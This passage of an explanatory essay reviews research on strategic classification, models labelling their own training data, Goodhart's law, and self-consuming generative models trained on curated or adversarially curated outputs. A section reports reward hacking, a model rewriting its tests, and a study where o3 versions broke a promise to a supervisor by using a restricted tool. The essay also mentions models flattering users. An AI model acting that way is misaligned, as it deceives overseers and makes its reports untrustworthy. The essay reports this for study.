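People can also respond to a classifier by trying to become qualified. In *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), Xie, Zuo and colleagues, including Zhang, let every unqualified person choose between manipulation, which the decision-maker may detect, and trying to improve, which may fail. They split the effect of these choices on the decision-maker's utility into a benefit from successful improvement, a loss from failed improvement and a loss from manipulation.

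The decision-maker can then give the benefit from improvement more weight than its own profit justifies, which lowers the threshold. On the credit-score data, with a weight of 1.5, the probability of manipulation fell from 21% to 14% for white applicants and from 28% to 16% for Black applicants. The equal opportunity gap fell from 0.055 to 0.028. The lender's utility fell from 0.704 to 0.701 on white applicants and from 0.203 to 0.189 on Black applicants. Again, the researchers assumed the costs and success rates, which a lender using the method would have to estimate through controlled experiments on applicants.

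### A model that labels its own training data

Gaming isn't necessary for the loop to go wrong. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024), Xie and Zhang assume that everything applicants do to raise their scores is real improvement. The trouble comes from the training labels. Human experts label a few cases each year, and the current model labels many more. The loop runs as follows:

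1. Applicants raise their features just far enough to pass last year's model. They are now more likely to be qualified, but some still aren't.
2. The model accepts everyone past its threshold and labels them all as qualified. At the threshold itself, perhaps only half of them are.
3. These labels enter the next training set. The new model learns from too many positive cases, so it is more lenient.
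4. The next applicants need less effort to pass. Fewer of them improve, and those who do improve by less.

Xie and Zhang illustrate the first three steps with a training set of four people, two of them labelled qualified. After four applicants adapt, three of them are truly qualified, but the model labels all four as qualified. Those four join the training set along with two more cases from human experts, so seven of the ten people are now labelled qualified, up from half.

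The fourth step is why acceptance and qualification can move in opposite directions. In this example, applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the chance that an applicant is qualified is (score/100)², which is 49% at a score of 70 and 9% at 30. Applicants can add up to 40 points, and added points improve their chance of being qualified as much as the points they already had. For simplicity, they respond to the current threshold instead of last year's. The table shows what happens as the threshold falls.

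| Threshold | Accepted | Truly qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% | 42% |
| 50 | 90% | 39% |
| 30 | 100% | 35% |
| 0 | 100% | 33% |

If no one made any effort, 33% of people would be qualified, so the classifier's leniency has removed the incentive to improve. The qualified share never falls below 33%, because effort can only help in this model.

Acceptance rises if the model fits its training data perfectly and higher feature values make qualification more likely. If human labels are also scarce enough, the model eventually accepts everyone. The fall in qualification is a less general result because it also depends on how features and qualification vary among the people the first model rejects. In simulations with 2,000 model labels for every 100 human ones, both patterns also appeared on data that broke these conditions. Some of that data was based on German credit records, but the applicants'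 responses were still simulated.

The proposed fix is to stop rounding the model's estimates. If the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of being qualified, the refined process labels the applicant positive with probability 0.6 instead of always. A hundred people at the threshold then add about fifty positive labels instead of a hundred, and the dynamics stabilise. The fix doesn't correct bias in the human labels. If the experts underrate one of two otherwise identical groups, the refined process preserves the gap indefinitely, while the original process closes it only by accepting everyone.

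Xie and Zhang then require demographic parity in every round of the refined process. Without this rule, a disadvantaged group can overtake the other in the next round, at least for some populations and costs, but with it the group stays disadvantaged if applicants know the threshold accurately enough. A plausible reason is that the rule lowers the group's threshold, so its members need to make less effort. This would resemble the "lack of motivation" effect in the 2020 paper.

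This is weaker evidence against fairness constraints than it may seem. The paper defines the disadvantaged group as the one with the lower acceptance rate under the unconstrained thresholds. While the rule is in force, both groups have the same acceptance rate. The disadvantaged group remains dependent on the rule, which is a real drawback if someone later repeals it, but its members are accepted more often in the meantime.

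### Which version of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about statistical regularities in monetary policy. Zhang and colleagues cite the law themselves to explain why manipulation damages a classifier. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and a goal:

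- **Regressional:** selecting for a high measure also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which applies the four variants to AI alignment, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** the link holds in the ordinary range but fails at extreme values.
- **Causal:** the decision-maker's own action breaks the link, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything.
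- **Adversarial:** other people with their own goals break it.

The exam game is adversarial, specifically what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The reward gives people a reason to raise the measure in a way its designer hadn't considered. At the threshold of 54.2, luck alone lowers the qualified share of admitted students from 100% to 80%, which is the regressional effect. Cheating lowers it further, to 39%.

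The self-labelling result is a causal Goodhart effect, even though its title mentions strategic agents. The applicants do what the decision-maker would want, but the measure becomes unreliable because the model generates its own labels. The 2024 paper on imitation describes an adversarial effect from cheating and a less obvious effect from failed improvement, which raises scores without raising qualification even though nobody intends to deceive. Successful improvement is not a Goodhart effect, because the score still reflects qualification.

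None of the three papers depends on the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. In the exam example, very strict selection makes the admitted group more reliable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from over-optimising a measure depends on how often the measure departs very far from the goal. When huge discrepancies are fairly common, pushing the measure higher can harm the goal. Cheaters in the exam can't produce huge discrepancies, because they score no better than qualified students.

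### When the trained model does the gaming

Zhang models people who game a trained system. A trained system can also game its graders, which is called reward hacking, for instance when a coding model rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. The grader then corresponds to the school, and the model to the student. Zhang's three papers don't discuss reward hacking, so the comparison rests on the structure of the two games.

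In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They call this tendency reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can hack out of narrow habit, and a reward-seeking model can behave well when the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, then trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

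The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The growing difference is good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but the trend appeared only on some tasks, and the figures don't describe the public version of o3.

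Strategic classification's principle of anticipating how people will respond to a classifier also applies well to AI training. In the exam example, the threshold that was best for honest students lost the school money once students responded to it. Similarly, a grader that reliably separates good answers from bad ones before training may fail on a model trained against it. Developers therefore need to judge a grader by the behaviour it produces at the end of training.

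The incentive to cheat carries over in part to AI training. A student cheats when the gain exceeds the fee for an impostor, and training tends to reinforce hacking when it earns more reward than honest attempts. Better detection should therefore help, as should tasks the model can solve. The finding that strict thresholds deter cheating would be misleading here, because it depends on impostors often failing hard exams. A model that rewrites the tests gets full marks however hard they are, so stricter tests make honest success rarer and hacking relatively more rewarding.

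Zhang's strategic school knows exactly how fees vary across the population, but AI developers don't know how the costs of hacks are distributed. Those costs can also change, since a hack that was hard to find at the start of training may be easy to repeat later. Theorists have begun to drop the assumption of known costs. Podimata describes a 2024 result by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, who show that a decision-maker who relies on a single guess about costs gets no useful guarantee unless the guess is exactly right. They propose preparing for the worst case within a range of costs instead.

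A bigger obstacle is that the students in Zhang's model respond to the classifier in a fixed way. They know the threshold and always cheat when it pays. Some theorists allow people to misjudge the rule or respond imperfectly, but training changes how an AI model responds. Early and late versions of o3, for example, reacted very differently to the same documents. AI models also act on beliefs about the grader that may be wrong, whereas the school in Zhang's model announces its rule.

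Unlike a school, developers can train the model to pursue something other than the grader's approval, but it is hard to check whether they have succeeded. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and an aligned one can behave identically while being graded, so training against bad behaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward.

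## Generative models trained on outputs that people select

In papers from 2025 and 2026, Zhang turns from models used to judge people to generative models, which produce text or images. The people in the feedback loop are now users who pick the outputs they like. Zhang and her co-authors connect this work to alignment research themselves, describing the goal as alignment with human preferences.

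A self-consuming loop is the repeated training of generative models on outputs of earlier models. It happens partly by accident, because training data collected from the web includes AI-generated material, and partly on purpose, because synthetic data is cheap. Early studies found that such loops can destroy the quality and variety of a model's outputs. But people rarely pass on everything a model produces. They select the outputs they prefer, and those become training data, a process researchers call curation. For example, the image generator Midjourney shows four images for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset, includes only the enlarged images.

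### What curation does to one model

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where curation leads. They describe users' choices with the Bradley–Terry rule, a standard model of preferences. Each output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, which measures how much users like it. A user who sees $K$ outputs picks $x_k$ with probability

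$$\Pr(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

If one image has a reward of 1 and another a reward of 0, users pick the better one 73% of the time.

Suppose a model produces these two kinds of image in equal numbers, and each user chooses between two random images. The better kind then makes up 62% of the images that users select. The next model learns to reproduce that mix, so 62% of the images it offers users are of the better kind. The share reaches 93% after five rounds and 99.7% after ten.

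Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until the model has lost its variety and produces only outputs with the highest reward, which are the ones users like most.

Developers also deliberately train models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward to people's comparisons of outputs and train the model to increase that reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, $t$ rounds of curation have the same effect as RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. The equivalent penalty in the self-consuming loop therefore weakens every round without anyone having to decide that it should, whereas developers who use RLHF have to choose its strength.

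Real data slows this down. If half of each training set in the example consists of real images, split equally between the two kinds, the better kind settles at 61%.

### Where reward misspecification enters

A self-consuming loop maximises whatever reward explains the curators' choices, whether or not the designers would approve of it. Nobody writes this objective down, and any gap between it and what the designers want is reward misspecification.

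In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and rewarded images that a classifier could label with confidence. The reward wasn't defined in terms of class, but classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. When two thirds of the training data was real, the mix stayed roughly even and the reward still rose.

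The curators may also be unrepresentative. Ferbach and colleagues note that the people who selected the images in one dataset were not a diverse group and came mostly from rich Western countries. Even sincere and representative curators wouldn't remove the problem. Someone who likes pictures of sunsets best probably still wants a model that draws other things, but the reward can't represent that preference because it scores one output at a time.

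When several parties curate a model's outputs, they may want different things. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model's owner filters the outputs and the public then decides which of them circulate. It proves that no repeated Bradley–Terry curation can simultaneously preserve diversity, give the owner and the public equal influence, and make the result independent of the starting point.

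*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), by Wei, Xie and colleagues including Zhang, assumes that users gradually come to like what the model shows them. If the model trains only on curated outputs, an output with a large enough head start eventually becomes the only one it produces. Users' tastes then match that output exactly, so the reward is as high as it can be, but it would be just as high if a different output had won. If a large enough share of the training data is reference data (real data with a fixed distribution), the model and users' preferences reach the same end point wherever they start. That end point depends on the reference data, so whoever chooses the data also influences what users will come to like.

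### Malicious curators

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, ask what happens when some of the curators are trying to do damage, for instance because a rival company hired them. A share $\phi$ of users choose according to a different reward, $\tilde r$. Leaving out the exact constants, the guarantee for a model trained only on curated outputs has the form

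$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}] + c_1(1-\phi)\,\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}] + c_2\,\phi\,\mathrm{Cov}_t[e^{r}, e^{\tilde r}]$$

with $c_1$ and $c_2$ positive. The variance term comes from honest users and never hurts. The covariance term comes from the malicious ones. If the outputs they favour also tend to be the ones honest users like, the covariance is positive and the true reward keeps rising. If it is negative, progress can fail, although a few malicious users may still be too weak to stop it.

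In the example with two kinds of image, suppose a third of users are malicious and always pick the worse image when they see one of each. The better image then wins only 49% of those comparisons, so its share falls every round and approaches zero. A minority can do this because honest users sometimes pick the worse image too.

Adding real data stops the collapse but doesn't repair the damage, because real data contains no information about which images users prefer. With half real data, the better kind of image settles at about 49%, compared with 61% when all users are honest. In Wei and Zhang's bound for mixed data, a negative covariance can likewise lower the guaranteed reward below that of the real data.

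They tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who liked airplanes best and trucks least. With honest curation, the model produced more and more airplanes. When manipulation affected a fifth of the comparisons, the model eventually produced mostly images from the least popular classes. Random errors in a fifth of the comparisons did less harm, though the results varied a lot between runs. Mixing in real images moved the model towards the real distribution of classes rather than towards what users wanted. The images still looked fine, so a developer who checked only image quality would have missed the problem.

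Wei and Zhang warn that discarding unusual choices as a defence could also remove the sincere preferences of minority groups and so create a fairness problem.

### When badly served users leave

Zhang's 2019 model of users leaving has a counterpart for language models. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, trained models on their own outputs while one group of users gradually withdrew. They measured two kinds of bias:

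- **Preference bias** is a model's leaning towards the advantaged group's content. In the main test, models continued 1,000 news articles, half from left-leaning and half from right-leaning outlets. The score is the share of continuations that a classifier labels right-leaning, so 0.5 is neutral.
- **Disparate bias** is the gap in performance between groups. Here the groups are easy and hard mathematics problems, and the gap is the difference in the share that a model solves at the first attempt.

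In the news test, left-leaning articles represented the disadvantaged group, and their share of the training data fell from 40% to 22% over three generations. Llama3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, started with a preference bias of 0.559, and the table shows its final bias.

| Training data | Each generation continues from the last | Each generation restarts from the base model |
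|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 0.598 | 0.609 |
| Model outputs | 0.714 | 0.649 |

The group's share shrank in all four cases, so the difference between the rows comes from the synthetic data. Text quality also fell, from 2.54 to 2.25 on a 0–3 scale, when each generation continued from the previous one on synthetic data.

Whether the departures matter much is less clear. Wang and colleagues conclude that the departures speed up the rise in bias. On an older model, Llama2-7B, bias reached 0.740 with departures and 0.706 in an ordinary self-consuming loop, but the ordinary loop also reused the same prompts every time. In a third version, with new prompts and constant group shares, bias reached 0.746, so the departures don't explain the difference on that model.

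Disparate bias decreased in the mathematics models (two versions of Qwen2.5-Math) as their overall accuracy fell. This would have counted as an improvement under a fairness constraint that only compared the two groups.

The departures in these experiments follow a fixed schedule and don't depend on how well the model serves anyone. Wang and colleagues explain that they had no access to data on real users' preferences from commercial systems. The result also depends on the training method. When they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, preference bias fell slightly instead of rising, from 0.631 to 0.613.

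Their remedy is to curate the model's outputs. The model generates several answers to each prompt, a rule scores them for fluency and similarity to a reference text, and more of the selected answers come from the disadvantaged group. This reduced bias more than any alternative on the news task and ranked second on a creative writing test. They caution that a badly designed rule could introduce new bias, which would be another case of reward misspecification.

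### Two models that train on each other's outputs

For one model with honest users, more curation raises the reward. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that this does not always hold when two models train on each other's outputs. (The first author is Yang Zhang, a colleague of Xueru Zhang at Ohio State.) The paper examines how the point where both models are performatively stable moves if one of them gets more curated data.

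Their simplest case is a text model that writes captions for images and an image model that draws from captions. Vectors $\theta$ and $\phi$ describe the two models' outputs:

$$\theta = W_1\phi + a\lambda, \qquad \phi = W_2\theta$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ describe how each model responds to the other, $\lambda$ is the amount of curation the text model gets, and $a$ is the direction in which curation pushes it. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the stable point:

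$$\theta^* = S a \lambda, \qquad S = (I - W_1W_2)^{-1}$$

When the loop converges, the sensitivity matrix $S$ equals $I + W_1W_2 + (W_1W_2)^2 + \dots$. The $I$ term gives the original push, and each later term adds what returns through the other model after another pass around the loop. If users' reward rises in direction $g$, the effect of a little more curation is $g \cdot Sa$. Without coupling, $S$ is the identity matrix and the effect is $g \cdot a$.

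As an illustration, let the first coordinate stand for accuracy and the second for detail. Users' reward depends only on accuracy, so $g = (1, 0)$. The captions they select are more accurate but less detailed, so $a = (1, -1)$. Let

$$W_1 = I, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.36 \\ 0.36 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 2.8 & 3.6 \\ 3.6 & 8.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Coupling changes the effect of curation from $+1$ to $2.8 - 3.6 = -0.8$, so more curation then makes the captions less accurate.

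The image model first trains on the sparser captions, and its images lose 0.36 in detail and 0.18 in accuracy. The text model then learns from those images, which cancels part of its gain. These effects repeat, each 0.9 times the size of the one before, because the largest eigenvalue of $W_2$ is 0.9. They therefore shrink toward zero and the loop converges, but they add up to a loss of 1.8 in accuracy. If the two models take turns, the text model is better off than at the start for the first eight rounds and worse off from the ninth, so a developer who measured the effect after two or three rounds would conclude that curation was working.

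The problem comes from the part of the push that is unrelated to the reward. If curation had favoured accuracy alone, with $a = (1, 0)$, coupling would have raised the effect from 1 to 2.8. Zhang and colleagues prove a general result that more curation helps if its direction is close enough to the direction that raises the reward. The two directions must be closer when $S$ distorts strongly.

The paper's own numerical example gives an effect of $-0.5$, but models that simply took turns retraining would never reach its fixed point. One eigenvalue of its $W_2$ is about $-1.64$, so each echo in that direction is larger than the last and the models would move away. The conclusion still holds, because the illustration above converges and also reverses the sign.

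The damage is also limited if both models keep enough real data. They then converge, and their final reward differs from what purely real data would give by at most an amount proportional to the share of data that isn't real.

### The experiments with two models

Zhang and colleagues ran three experiments, which support the theory to different degrees.

The first uses artificial models with 24 parameters each, so the exact answer is known. Curated data made up 40% of the first model's training data. At a coupling strength of 0.2, a little more curation raised both models' rewards. At 0.9, it still raised the first model's reward but lowered the second's, even though the push that reached the second model was in a direction that should have helped. This confirms the distortion, but the harm was to the second model rather than the first.

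The second experiment used two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, one with simulated users who liked warm colours and the other with users who liked cool ones. Each round used 8,000 images, half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images for the warm model, which raised its curated share to 60%. Its reward rose when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but fell in a setting with a larger share. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting preferences, because much of the extra "curated" data came from a model whose users wanted the opposite. This explanation is simpler and less surprising than distortion by the sensitivity matrix. When the models took 70% and 80% of their synthetic data from each other, both ended with low rewards and extra curation made little difference.

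The third used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. One learned to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, and each trained only on data the other generated. Each model's reward barely changed on its own task and improved on the other's texts, so curation didn't backfire here. But a developer who tested each model only on its intended task would have seen almost no sign that the models were influencing each other.

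Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could try to detect backfiring by slightly changing the amount of curation and watching the response. However, they say that estimating the matrices accurately for large models remains an unsolved problem.

### What "alignment" means here

All these experiments use small models, and their rewards come from formulas rather than from choices made by real users. For example, the summarising model got the highest reward for summaries of exactly 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) that repeated common words from the article without copying whole phrases.

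The colour experiment is an example of reward misspecification. Its reward mostly counted strongly coloured pixels in the right range of hues, with a small penalty for departing from the overall statistics of real photographs. As training went on, more of the images became blurry fields of nearly uniform colour in which the original subject was unrecognisable. A slight preference for warm photographs is reasonable, but maximising warmth produces useless images, which is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Zhang and colleagues chose the reward to create a strong conflict and present the experiment as a stress test, but by their definition the model was becoming better aligned as its images degraded.

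That definition is the expected reward of a model's outputs on a set of test inputs $\mathcal{E}$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{E},\; x\sim p_\theta(x\mid y)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $y$ is the input and $x$ the model's output. $J$ measures alignment in a narrow sense, and it suits a theorem about curation because it is a single number. AI safety researchers usually use the word more broadly, to mean that a system pursues what people actually want, including when nobody is scoring it. The two senses can differ even when users choose sincerely. If users prefer flattering answers to correct ones, a model that flatters them has a high $J$. If users' tastes drift towards whatever the model shows them, $J$ can rise without the model changing.
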